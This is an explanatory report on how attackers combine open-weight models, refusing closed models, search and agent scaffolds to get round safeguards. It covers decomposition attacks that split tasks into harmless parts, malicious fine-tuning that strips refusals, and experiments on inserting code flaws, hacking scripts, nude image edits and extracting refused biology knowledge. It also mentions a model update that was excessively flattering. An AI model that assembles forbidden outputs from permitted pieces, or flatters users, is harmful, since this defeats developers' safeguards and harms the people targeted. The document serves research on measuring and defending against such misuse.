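# Misuse that combines open-weight models with closed models, web search and agent scaffolds

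## Open models, closed models and the attacker who uses both

People who want to misuse AI can split the work among several models, giving each one the part it can do without refusing. They usually pair an open-weight model, which they download and control, with a more capable closed model that a company runs and safeguards. Developers mostly test their models for misuse one at a time, but Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models can each pass such a test and still produce together what neither would produce alone. Their argument depends on a difference in the safeguards that open-weight and closed models can have.

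### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are useful. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it. Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and the DeepSeek models are open-weight. A closed model stays on its provider's computers, and users send and receive text through a website or a programming interface. Claude, Gemini and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed.

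"Open-weight" is a narrower description than "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

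The stage at which safeguards are applied matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts them this way. During training, a developer can remove dangerous material from the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. When the model goes into a product, the developer can add filters that screen user inputs and model outputs. After that, the provider can monitor accounts for signs of abuse and ban users.

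Safeguards stay with an open-weight model only if they were trained into its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter off. Monitoring and bans depend on user accounts, which people running a model at home don't have.

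That leaves refusals, which are fragile too. Developers train models to refuse, and further training can remove that behavior. Further training on a chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning. When the aim is to remove refusals or raise dangerous capability, it is called malicious fine-tuning, though developers also do this themselves to test a model before release. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. These uncensored models rarely or never refuse, and an attacker can download one that somebody else has made. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

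Removing the knowledge looks more promising than training a model to withhold it, though it has limits. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject have not lasted well, and Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving the subject out of the training data seems to last longer. According to Casper and colleagues, several teams reduced their models' knowledge of biological risks this way, but one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had no useful effect. It is also unclear how to filter out offensive hacking without losing defensive security, which draws on much the same knowledge. And removing knowledge from a model protects less if the attacker can get the knowledge elsewhere, which is the purpose of most of the combinations below.

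Releasing weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded over three million times a month. Even if a developer stops distributing a model, the copies people have already downloaded keep working.

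*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that many closed models are also vulnerable to malicious fine-tuning, since their providers sell fine-tuning as a service. It notes that researchers have used malicious fine-tuning successfully on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on the open Llama 2. This narrows the difference between open and closed models, but a provider that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, monitor the altered model and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

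A second qualification is that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. (Some of them work at Z.ai, which releases such models.) They also observe that one altered copy can reach many users. The expertise is therefore mainly a barrier for the first person who removes the refusals. Everyone who uses the altered copy still has to buy computing power or rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle notice the misuse.

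Open-weight models have substantial benefits alongside these risks. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of small languages can adapt a model to their language when no company would do it for them, and safety researchers can study a model's internals. Tse and colleagues note that defenders also benefit, since they can run and modify an open-weight model for their own security work.

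### Tools, scaffolds, helpful-only models and uplift

A model on its own turns text into more text, but tool use lets it get results from other programs. For example, a model asked for the square root of 7,921 can write a short request to a calculator program. Other software runs the calculator and passes the answer, 89, back to the model, which finishes its reply.

That other software is a scaffold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also uses the calculator as its example of scaffolding, but scaffolds can be much more elaborate. One for planning a holiday might have the model write a list of steps, look up train times, keep a running note of the budget, pass the hotel's emails to a second, cheaper model for translation, and continue until it has an itinerary. A model in a scaffold that lets it work through many steps like this is usually called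 an agent.

A helpful-only model is a version of a model without refusal training, which developers use to find out what the model can do. For example, if a chatbot is trained to answer every question about medicine for dogs with advice to ask a vet, a tester can't tell from its reply whether it could work out the right dose of a worming tablet. The helpful-only version gives an answer, which a vet can check. An uncensored model behaves similarly, but outsiders make it from a downloaded model, whereas a developer normally keeps its helpful-only version in-house.

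Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model or tool than without it. If 50 in 100 beginners can repair a slipping bicycle gear with web search, and 70 in 100 can do it with web search and a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is 20 percentage points. If the comparison group had no help at all and only 10 in 100 succeeded, the same 70 would be an uplift of 60 points. An uplift figure therefore means little without its baseline, which is the set of models and tools people are assumed to have already. Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that baseline, relies on the same comparison.

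### Hard but innocent, easy but objectionable

Jones and colleagues observe that many harmful tasks combine innocent parts that take real ability with plainly objectionable parts that take little. A fraudulent job application is one example.

Suppose someone who has never worked as a hospital accountant wants a job as one. They ask a strong closed model for a CV with an invented degree, three years at an employer who never hired them and a reference from a manager who doesn't exist. The model refuses. A small uncensored model complies but gets the accounting terms wrong, so the recruiter rejects the application.

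So the applicant splits the job between the two models. He or she asks the closed model for a sample CV and covering letter for a mid-career hospital accountant, along with likely interview questions and good answers. Careers advisers provide this kind of help every day, and there is no reason to refuse it. The uncensored model then only has to add the false degree, the false dates and a two-line reference. The closed model, which would not have helped with the fraud, has supplied the writing and the professional knowledge.

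Decomposition means splitting a task and giving each part to the model best suited to it. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the attacker words a request to get past a model's refusals, decomposition leaves the strong model's safeguards working as its developer intended. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without ever producing a harmful output. In their formal version, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt at each turn until an output meets the goal.

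The applicant could have typed the lies in by hand, so for one application the uncensored model saves only a few minutes. It starts to matter when someone wants three hundred applications, each under a different name, or cannot do the last step themselves.

A more serious limit is that decomposition only works if the hard part of the task is not the objectionable part. If it is, the strong model refuses it and the weak one fails at it, so the attacker gains nothing by dividing the task. How much decomposition matters therefore depends on how many harmful tasks can be split this way, and in particular on whether the most serious ones can. Jones and colleagues write that "many" can, and demonstrate it for insecure code, hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images. These examples are good evidence that the pattern exists, but they don't show how common it is.

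### Four kinds of help for a downloaded model

A closed model answering questions on the day is only one of the things an attacker can add to an open-weight model. There are broadly four:

1. A closed model at the time of use, as in the job application.
2. A closed model's answers as training data. The attacker collects harmless answers from a field close to the one they care about and fine-tunes the open-weight model on them, and its harmful capability rises as well. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tried this in hazardous chemistry and closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model.
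3. Search and specialist tools. The open-weight model looks up facts that its training left out, or hands a problem to a program built for it, much as a chatbot that plays chess badly could pass the position to a chess engine.
4. A scaffold, which lets the model plan, check its work and keep going over many steps where a single answer would fall short.

These methods differ in who might notice the misuse. An attacker who consults a closed model during the job sends its provider a stream of requests, even if each one looks innocent. An attacker who uses a closed model to produce training data may finish all contact with the provider long before any harm occurs. A search company receives the queries but usually doesn't know their purpose. A scaffold running on the attacker's own machine need not involve any outside party. An attacker can also combine all four, with the scaffold sending one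 question to a search engine and another to a closed model.

### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

How much a closed model can add depends on how much better it is than the model the attacker already has. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

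A lag measured like this grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. Averages are steadier. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the mean lag since January at four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, gets about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, though an attacker can't send requests to an unreleased model.

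Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months suits a defender who wants to know when today's closed capabilities will be available without safeguards. For an attacker choosing a model to pair with another now, the difference in ability matters more. That difference isn't trivial, since Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

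For hacking, most estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, bases the figure in its title on Epoch AI's index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026, found the gap broadly unchanged. On three simulated networks, Kimi did about as well as a closed model from June.

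However, it is doubtful that open models lag further in hacking than in general ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found the reverse for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its hacking skills were similar to those of a closed model four months older, while its overall ability was similar to that of one six months older. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that any single number for the gap doesn't show which capabilities the models have, and AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields. A three-month lag on a general index is therefore weak evidence of the lag in a particular field such as biology.

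The lag also changes what "weak model" means. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the weak models were from the Llama 2 generation and the strong ones were versions of Claude 3. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 has a weaker model that scores higher than any closed model that was publicly available before September.

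## How a weak model and a refusing model can divide a task

Jones and colleagues tested whether an attacker can combine two safe models to do harm. They first defined what the attacker may do with the models, then ran four experiments using closed models as they stood in April and May 2024. They published the work in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

### What the attacker may do

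The attacker has a set of models, $\mathcal{M}$. Each model $m$ turns a prompt $x$ into an output $o = m(x)$. A success test $r$ gives 1 if the output meets the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. For example, if the goal is a program with a hidden flaw, $r(o) = 1$ when the program works and contains the flaw.

At each turn, the attacker reads a transcript of the models used so far, with their prompts and outputs, and picks the next model and prompt. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes the test, and loses after $N$ turns without one. If the set contains only one model, this amounts to asking whether someone can misuse that model. A second model helps the attacker if it can do something that the first one can't or won't.

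Jones and colleagues point out a gap in their own definition. An attacker who can already write the harmful text could paste it into a prompt and ask a model to copy it. The copy passes the test, so the model counts as misused even though it added nothing to the text. The result is therefore informative only if the attacker is bounded, that is, unable to produce the harmful output alone.

Such a bound is realistic when the attacker wants outputs in bulk, like the applicant with three hundred applications, and has to fix a procedure in advance. It is also realistic when the models are better than any human at the task. The experiments mainly test the bulk case, not that of a skilled programmer with one target, who could add the flaw by hand.

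The definition assumes that the attacker can apply the success test, but someone who can't write a hacking script may not be able to tell whether one works. Even some of the paper's authors struggled to judge the code without a model's help. The experiments ran each procedure only once per task, although the definition allows retries up to the limit of $N$ turns, so a persistent attacker who can recognise success should do better than the reported scores. An attacker who can't will have to guess which of many scripts work.

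### A human plan or the weak model's own

In manual decomposition, a person works out how to divide a whole class of tasks, as the job applicant did. Each task in that class then takes only two model calls, one for the ordinary version and one for the objectionable change.

Some tasks have no obvious ordinary version to start from. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model work out what help it needed, a method they call automated decomposition. The weak model is like a pupil who has to write an essay in French about her holiday, with a tutor who won't do homework. She asks the tutor for three other short texts, such as a letter to a cousin, a description of a market and a weather report, and the tutor willingly writes them. She then writes her own essay using the three texts for reference, and it is better than she could have managed alone.

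The weak model first proposes three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The strong model solves them, and the weak model then attempts the original task with the three solutions in its prompt. This takes five calls per task, and no human has to understand the subject. However, the weak model must be able to tell which harmless tasks would be useful.

Either kind of gain might come just from working in steps, with the second model adding nothing. Jones and colleagues therefore ran two controls for each weak model. In the first, the model got the harmful task directly. In the second, it did all of the pair's steps itself. A pair shows a benefit from combining models only if it beats both controls.

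### Insecure code

The first experiment used manual decomposition. The attacker wants a useful program that contains a deliberate security flaw, perhaps to slip it into a public software project and exploit it later. The experiment had 300 tasks, made from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. One of three versions of Claude 3 wrote the program from a prompt that didn't mention any flaw, and an open-weight model then edited the flaw in. GPT-4 judged whether the final program would work and whether it had the flaw.

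Success rates on the 300 tasks, in percent:

| Open-weight model | Asked directly | Editing its own program | Editing Claude 3 Haiku's | Editing Claude 3 Sonnet's | Editing Claude 3 Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
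| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, solved none of the 300 tasks on its own because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B solved 6 when asked directly and 10 when it edited its own programs. It solved 128 when it edited programs written by Opus.

Fewer refusals explain only part of this jump. Llama 2 70B produced no script for 46% of the direct requests. When it edited its own programs, its refusals fell to 3%, but its success rate only reached 3.3%. The rest of the gain came from having a better program to start with.

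The other rows show smaller changes. Mixtral, a larger model from the same company as Mistral 7B, scored 25.3% alone and 24.3% with Haiku, so adding Haiku did not help. With Opus it scored 31.3%, but that six-point gain is not far outside the margin of error. Working in steps without Claude made both Mistral models worse.

Llama 2 13B never scored above 4.0%, mostly because it refused. Even when given one of Claude's programs, it produced no script about 84% of the time. Jones and colleagues used the ordinary chat versions of these models, not uncensored ones, so this row probably understates what an attacker could have got from the same weights.

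Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises with the quality of both models, but the evidence for this in the table is only weak. Llama 2 70B reached 39.0% when paired with Haiku, the smallest Claude, and replacing Haiku with Opus added less than four points. On its own, Mixtral did about as well as Mistral 7B, but it did worse in all three pairings. Success seems to depend on whether the strong model's program is good enough and whether the weak model will edit it without breaking it.

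### Hacking scripts, images and persuasion

The second language experiment used automated decomposition on 130 hacking tasks, each requiring a single script. Mixtral solved 14 tasks (10.8%) directly, 11 (8.5%) with worked examples it wrote itself, and 28 (21.5%) with worked examples from Opus. Opus alone solved only 1.5% because it refused nearly all of the tasks.

Pairing the models doubled Mixtral's score, but almost four in five of its scripts still failed. Mistral 7B gained far less, rising from 2.3% to 6.2% at best, or from three scripts to eight. A model that can barely do a task alone may not gain much from good examples of similar tasks.

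Claude 3 Haiku also served as the weak model. It scored 3.8% when asked directly and 13.1% with Opus's examples. However, it reached 10.8% with examples it had written itself, so most of the gain came from working in steps. Haiku is a closed model with safeguards, and it refused 85% of the direct requests but only about half once its prompt contained worked examples. The finishing model therefore doesn't have to be uncensored, or even open-weight, if it refuses inconsistently.

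The image experiment followed the manual plan. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a clothed adult in each scene, and the older open-weight model Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited the picture to add nudity. Across three sets of 100 scenes, the pair succeeded on 14%, 30% and 54%. Stable Diffusion alone, also working in two steps, succeeded on 4%, 2% and 12%. The authors judged the pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

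The persuasion experiment is the weakest of the four. Mistral 7B wrote tweets meant to make particular people think worse of a politician, with help from Opus on harmless tasks about the same people's past tweets. GPT-4 simulated these people. With one target at a time, the pair succeeded 71.7% of the time, against 68.0% for Mistral 7B working through the same steps alone. With two targets at once, the figures were 33.7% and 25.3%. The paper reports relative improvements of 5% and 33%, which correspond to 3.7 percentage points, within the margin of error, and 8.4 percentage points. Mistral 7B scored only 47.3% when asked directly, so for a single target nearly all of the improvement came from working in steps.

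### How much weight the scores can bear

Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions and the hacking tasks because it produced harder ones than the other models tested. Claude can probably answer its own questions well, which may inflate the scores of any pair that includes it. The paper acknowledges that its tasks are somewhat less varied than human-written ones would be.

A bigger worry is that GPT-4 judged whether the programs and scripts would work by reading them rather than running them. This was done to limit costs, since the code experiment alone had about 12,000 outputs to label. Jones and colleagues argue that an inaccurate judge should hurt pairs and single models equally, because the same weak model writes the final text in both cases. This is only partly convincing, because much of the final text in the pairs comes from Claude, and a judge swayed by tidy code would favour it.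 Such a bias could easily explain a gain of four or six points, but is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The image experiment, which used human judges, shows the same pattern.

Jones and colleagues also made only a light attempt to jailbreak the closed models, and they expect that stronger jailbreaks would have outperformed the model pairs on some tasks. So although the experiments show that an attacker could get help from Claude 3 without a jailbreak, they can't establish that an attacker in 2024 would have chosen decomposition over a jailbreak.

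Finally, the scores are out of date because the models are from 2023 and early 2024. An uncensored copy of a leading open-weight model from late 2026 could very likely do most of these tasks alone, so repeating the test with it would show little gain from pairing. That wouldn't refute the argument, which is about tasks that are too hard for the model the attacker controls, and for a newer model those are harder tasks than the ones tested.

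### Later experiments with newer models

The pattern has reappeared with newer models. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, used harder questions and also supplied the missing comparison with jailbreaks. On 50 biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, while decomposition with a small open-weight model reached 45.3%, or 50.6% in an improved version. (A refusal counts as a wrong answer, which is why the first figure is lower than guessing would give.)

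Decomposition did not score highest on every model. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a simple jailbreak scored 67.3%, slightly more than the best decomposition at 65.6%. Brown and colleagues found that decomposition had its largest advantage on the models that refused most reliably. This would be expected if decomposition doesn't depend on overcoming refusals, and it suggests that better refusal training will push attackers towards decomposition.

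*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful office tasks involving databases, messages and stored files. When six of the agents received each task whole, they refused 88% to 96% of the tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When they received the same tasks as separate steps, they refused at least one step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks and completed 42.7% to 68.3%. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, given the whole tasks, refused none of them and completed none.

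In that experiment, GPT-4o split the tasks and one agent carried out all the steps, whereas Jones and colleagues used pairs of models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer of the split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which is evidence against a simple rule that stronger models pose more risk. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the stronger models' lower completion rates to overthinking. For all seven agents, most of the remaining failures were mistakes rather than refusals.

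The 2024 experiments fixed the plan before the first call. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) reports that a weak model that repeatedly consults a strong model that refuses the full task, adapting its questions as it learns, also outperforms both the weak model alone and direct requests to the strong one. None of these experiments measures how often people divide tasks this way. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results and notes that an estimate would require providers' private logs.

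### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

A year before the experiments by Jones and colleagues, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter on a model's outputs can stop a user from assembling something forbidden out of permitted pieces. They called the method a mosaic prompt. A harmful program is made of functions that also appear in harmless programs, and a user can request each one in a separate conversation. The filter checks each piece without access to the plan that joins them. They credit Isaac Asimov with an early version, in which several robots that may not harm humans each do something innocent, and their combined actions poison someone.

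The argument proves less than it may seem to. In the extreme case, a model that outputs only single letters can produce any text for a user who knows which letters to ask for, but that user already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a mosaic works only for someone who knows how the pieces fit together, and that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. As with the photocopier, the analysis has to assume a limit on what the attacker already knows or can do.

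Jones and colleagues identified a larger set of tasks at risk. The 2023 argument covers only tasks in which the filtered model will provide every piece. If the user also has a weak model, some pieces can be openly objectionable, as long as they are easy enough for that model. In automated decomposition, the weak model also works out which pieces to request, so the user doesn't need to know how to divide the task.

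At about the same time, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguished jailbreaks from decompositions by what the attacker wants. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to produce an output from a forbidden set. The score is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise, and a model is secure against this attacker if the score is always 0. In a decomposition, the attacker wants to learn more about a forbidden question and doesn't care whether any single answer breaks a rule. The paper calls this attacker an inferential adversary, because the harmful conclusion is inferred outside the model that supplied the facts.

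Decomposing a task may produce no forbidden answer for an output filter to catch. Some jailbreaks also take many turns, leading a model gradually from innocent talk to a forbidden answer, but they still need that answer at the end, so a good filter could catch it.

### Measuring what leaks

If no single answer is forbidden, a tester can't count forbidden answers. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much the attacker has learned. They take a multiple-choice question that the attacker shouldn't be able to answer, and record the probability that the attacker's own model gives to the correct option, before and after it consults the refusing model. The leakage is

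$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \times \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the right answer now seems. By itself, it would score a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. But an attacker at 0.9% still has almost no idea of the answer, while one at 90% is nearly sure. Multiplying the logarithm by the final probability corrects for this. With natural logarithms, the first rise then scores about 0.02 and the second about 1.98.

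The score also depends on how confident the attacker was beforehand. An attacker who goes from 90% to 98% sure of the right answer scores only 0.08. Because the formula measures uplift over the attacker's own model, the same answers from the same closed model leak less as open-weight models improve. Growing more confident in a wrong answer adds nothing to the score, which makes sense for a measure of danger.

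Glukhov and colleagues selected 744 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters flagged as unsafe. Three small open-weight models served as attackers. Each could send up to six questions to a larger model protected by filters before answering the original question. On average, this method yielded more information than PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak, and triggered the filters less often.

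The method also continued to work against a model after unlearning had cut its score on the full set of test questions from 66% to 37.5%, presumably because the model retained enough ordinary knowledge of the surrounding field. All of the larger models in this experiment were open-weight models standing in for closed ones, and the filters checked only individual exchanges.

Decomposition failed on some questions that asked for a single fact, such as a number. These questions have no useful parts, and the attacking model sometimes just repeated them instead of splitting them. In other cases, the smaller questions left out context that the larger model needed. Decomposition suits problems that someone can reason through from ordinary knowledge, but it is of little use for finding an isolated secret.

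Leakage measures knowledge, but some of the help in Jones and colleagues' experiments was labour. A competent programmer who has Claude write 300 programs may save months of work but learn nothing from them, so the leakage formula would score that help near zero.

### What it costs to limit the leaks

Glukhov and colleagues then ask what a provider would have to give up in order to guarantee that leakage stays below some limit, $\varepsilon$. Their simplest defence works by lottery. With probability $t$ the user gets the model's real answer, and otherwise an empty reply. If the most that any answer could leak is $L$, the provider can keep the expected leakage within the limit by setting

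$$t = \frac{\varepsilon}{L}$$

or $t = 1$ if $L$ is already below the limit. An empty reply is useless to an honest user, so wherever the lottery applies, the model keeps exactly the fraction $t$ of its usefulness. Suppose that the worst answer could leak 2 units, roughly the rise from 10% to 90% above, and that the provider will accept 0.5. Then $t$ is a quarter, and a student with an innocent reason for asking gets an answer one time in four.

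This gets worse with several questions. In the simplest case, the answers don't reinforce one another and the bounds on their leakage add up. To keep ten questions within the same total of 0.5, the provider has to limit each to 0.05, and the student now gets one answer in forty. If the answers do reinforce one another, the bound on total leakage is higher than that sum.

A lottery is not a sensible defence for a provider to use, and a cleverer one could block the risky answers and let the others through. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for every defence that stays within the limit. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only if they want different information from the attacker. Someone asking for help with a sonnet loses nothing, but a locksmith who wants to understand why a certain lock fails needs almost the same knowledge as a burglar, so any defence that withholds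 it from the burglar also withholds it from the locksmith.

This establishes that there is a trade-off, but not how large it is. Calculating $L$ requires the worst case over every possible prompt and every state of knowledge an attacker might start from, which nobody can compute for a real model. The guarantee is also stricter than most providers would want, since they might accept some leakage to a few attackers in order to serve everyone else.

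The bound also assumes that the provider can't tell honest users from attackers. If it can, it may answer the former and refuse the latter, which is why the 2023 paper recommended access controls and user monitoring, as in ordinary computer security. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies attackers who spread their requests over identities that the provider can't connect. It derives exact limits for a simplified model and finds that, if honest requests arrive in the same way, stronger protection requires blocking more honest users.

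## Measuring how much a refusing model still helps

To measure how much a refusing model helps an attacker, a tester needs tasks that the attacker's own model fails and the stronger model refuses. Ordinary safety benchmarks contain very few such tasks, so Brown and colleagues built a set of 50 biology questions, the source of the GPT-5 scores in the previous section. They named it Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses because they also used it to test defenses that monitor many requests together.

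### Why ordinary benchmarks miss it

Most safety benchmarks check whether one model complies with one harmful prompt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, compares a model's responses to single prompts with and without a jailbreak. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 risky biology prompts to 52 models and recorded whether each model supplied what the prompt asked for, but not whether the answer was correct. Both tests are useful for comparing safeguards, but a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score even if a user could get the same knowledge from it in pieces.

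Running an existing benchmark with two models isn't enough to measure how much a refusing model helps, because the tasks are usually too easy or too innocent. Brown and colleagues found that leading models almost never refuse the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, so an attacker could ask them directly. Open-weight models already solve most of the harder tasks in HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test, so an attacker wouldn't need a refusing model's help with those. Tests of agents have a similar problem. When Kothamasu and colleagues ran three agents on an earlier benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, the agents refused only 11% to 29% of the harmful tasks and completed 30% to 66% of them, even though each task was given whole.

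Brown and colleagues make the same complaint about the hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues used. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly all of them in 2024, but Brown and colleagues say that strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the published examples. An attacker with access to those models would have no reason to use a second one.

### Uplift as a subtraction

Brown and colleagues define uplift as the success rate with the strong model's help, minus the weak model's success rate alone:

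$$\text{uplift} = s(\text{weak} + \text{strong}) - s(\text{weak})$$

The strong model keeps its safeguards throughout. In the main experiment, the weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On its own, it did no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing on the 50 four-option questions. With GPT-5's help it reached 50.6%, an uplift of about 26 percentage points, or 13 more correct answers.

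The calculation sensibly leaves out GPT-5's own score of 1.3%, since the attacker has both models and cares only about what the second one adds. The measure is also simpler than the leakage formula of Glukhov and colleagues, because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, not the attacker's confidence in each option.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can also serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for an inexperienced person. This is doubtful for laboratory work, where choosing the right option is very different from carrying out a procedure. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave beginners no statistically significant overall improvement at laboratory tasks. However, many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made an effect harder to detect.

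### Three requirements and fifty questions

A question is usable only if it meets three requirements:

1. It is too hard for the weak model. Otherwise the attacker needs no help.
2. The strong model refuses it. Otherwise the attacker can ask directly.
3. A helpful-only model can answer it. Otherwise the strong model has no useful knowledge to give away.

Few questions meet all three criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote candidates based on WMDP questions, and Brown and colleagues filtered them for correctness, refusal and difficulty. The first round produced 15 usable questions, a second round on topics missing from the first added 26, and a third added 16. They then removed the seven most similar questions, which left 50. They report 4,800 candidates, but the three rounds in their appendix add up to 7,500, so they kept about 1% of candidates by the first count or 0.7% by the second.

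They also looked for usable questions among difficult academic problems and standard jailbreak prompts and found none, so a tester can't expect to find many by relabelling an old benchmark. Such tasks may not be rare in the world, though, since a model with its own safety training wrote the candidates and may have made them mild. The same procedure yielded only 15 usable questions on computer security.

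### Where splitting the question works best

The improved version of decomposition used more sub-questions and a small model trained to split harmless questions. It reached 50.6% on GPT-5 and also had the highest score on Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3. On several less guarded models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, jailbreaks did as well or better.

This pattern arises because a successful jailbreak gets the strong model to reason about the whole question, whereas decomposition gets only fragments from it, and a much weaker model has to choose which fragments to request and put them together. On WMDP, where the strong model would answer the whole question, Brown and colleagues found that splitting it up lowered accuracy. Decomposition is therefore worthwhile mainly against a model whose refusals are hard to break. The WMDP result also makes it unlikely that the gains on refused questions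 come just from using more computation on each one.

The security questions fit the same explanation. The target models refused fewer of them when asked directly, and decomposition brought smaller gains than in biology.

An attacker with more time or a better jailbreak might, however, do much better on GPT-5 than the 18.7% reached by the best jailbreak Brown and colleagues tested. They allowed each jailbreak only 12 calls to the strong model, to match the budget for decomposition. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the most capable Claude models they tested lost little accuracy when jailbroken.

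### A stronger download leaves less to gain

Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models in place of the 7B one. This table gives the share of correct answers in percent, with the uplift in percentage points:

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 85 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 10 | 88 | 20 |
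| Kimi K2 | about 50 | 76 | about 26 | 83 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 37 | 81 | 47 |

Qwen2.5-72B, released almost a year before GPT-5, scored 68% working alone, while the small model scored 50.6% with GPT-5's help. An attacker who could run the larger model therefore did not need to combine the small model with GPT-5. GPT-5's help raised the small model's score by 26 points, but that uplift applies to someone whose only other tool is a very small model.

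Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B seem to gain the most, but partly because they refused some of the questions when used alone. Uncensored copies would presumably start from a higher score and gain less. To measure what the strong model adds, a tester should first remove the weak model's refusals, because an attacker can do that without GPT-5.

Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points to Qwen3-235B's score and 20 to Qwen2.5-72B's. Brown and colleagues spent less effort tuning these runs, so the gains could be larger. A refusing model can evidently help a capable open-weight one, though by less than the headline comparison suggests.

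### How far the scores can be trusted

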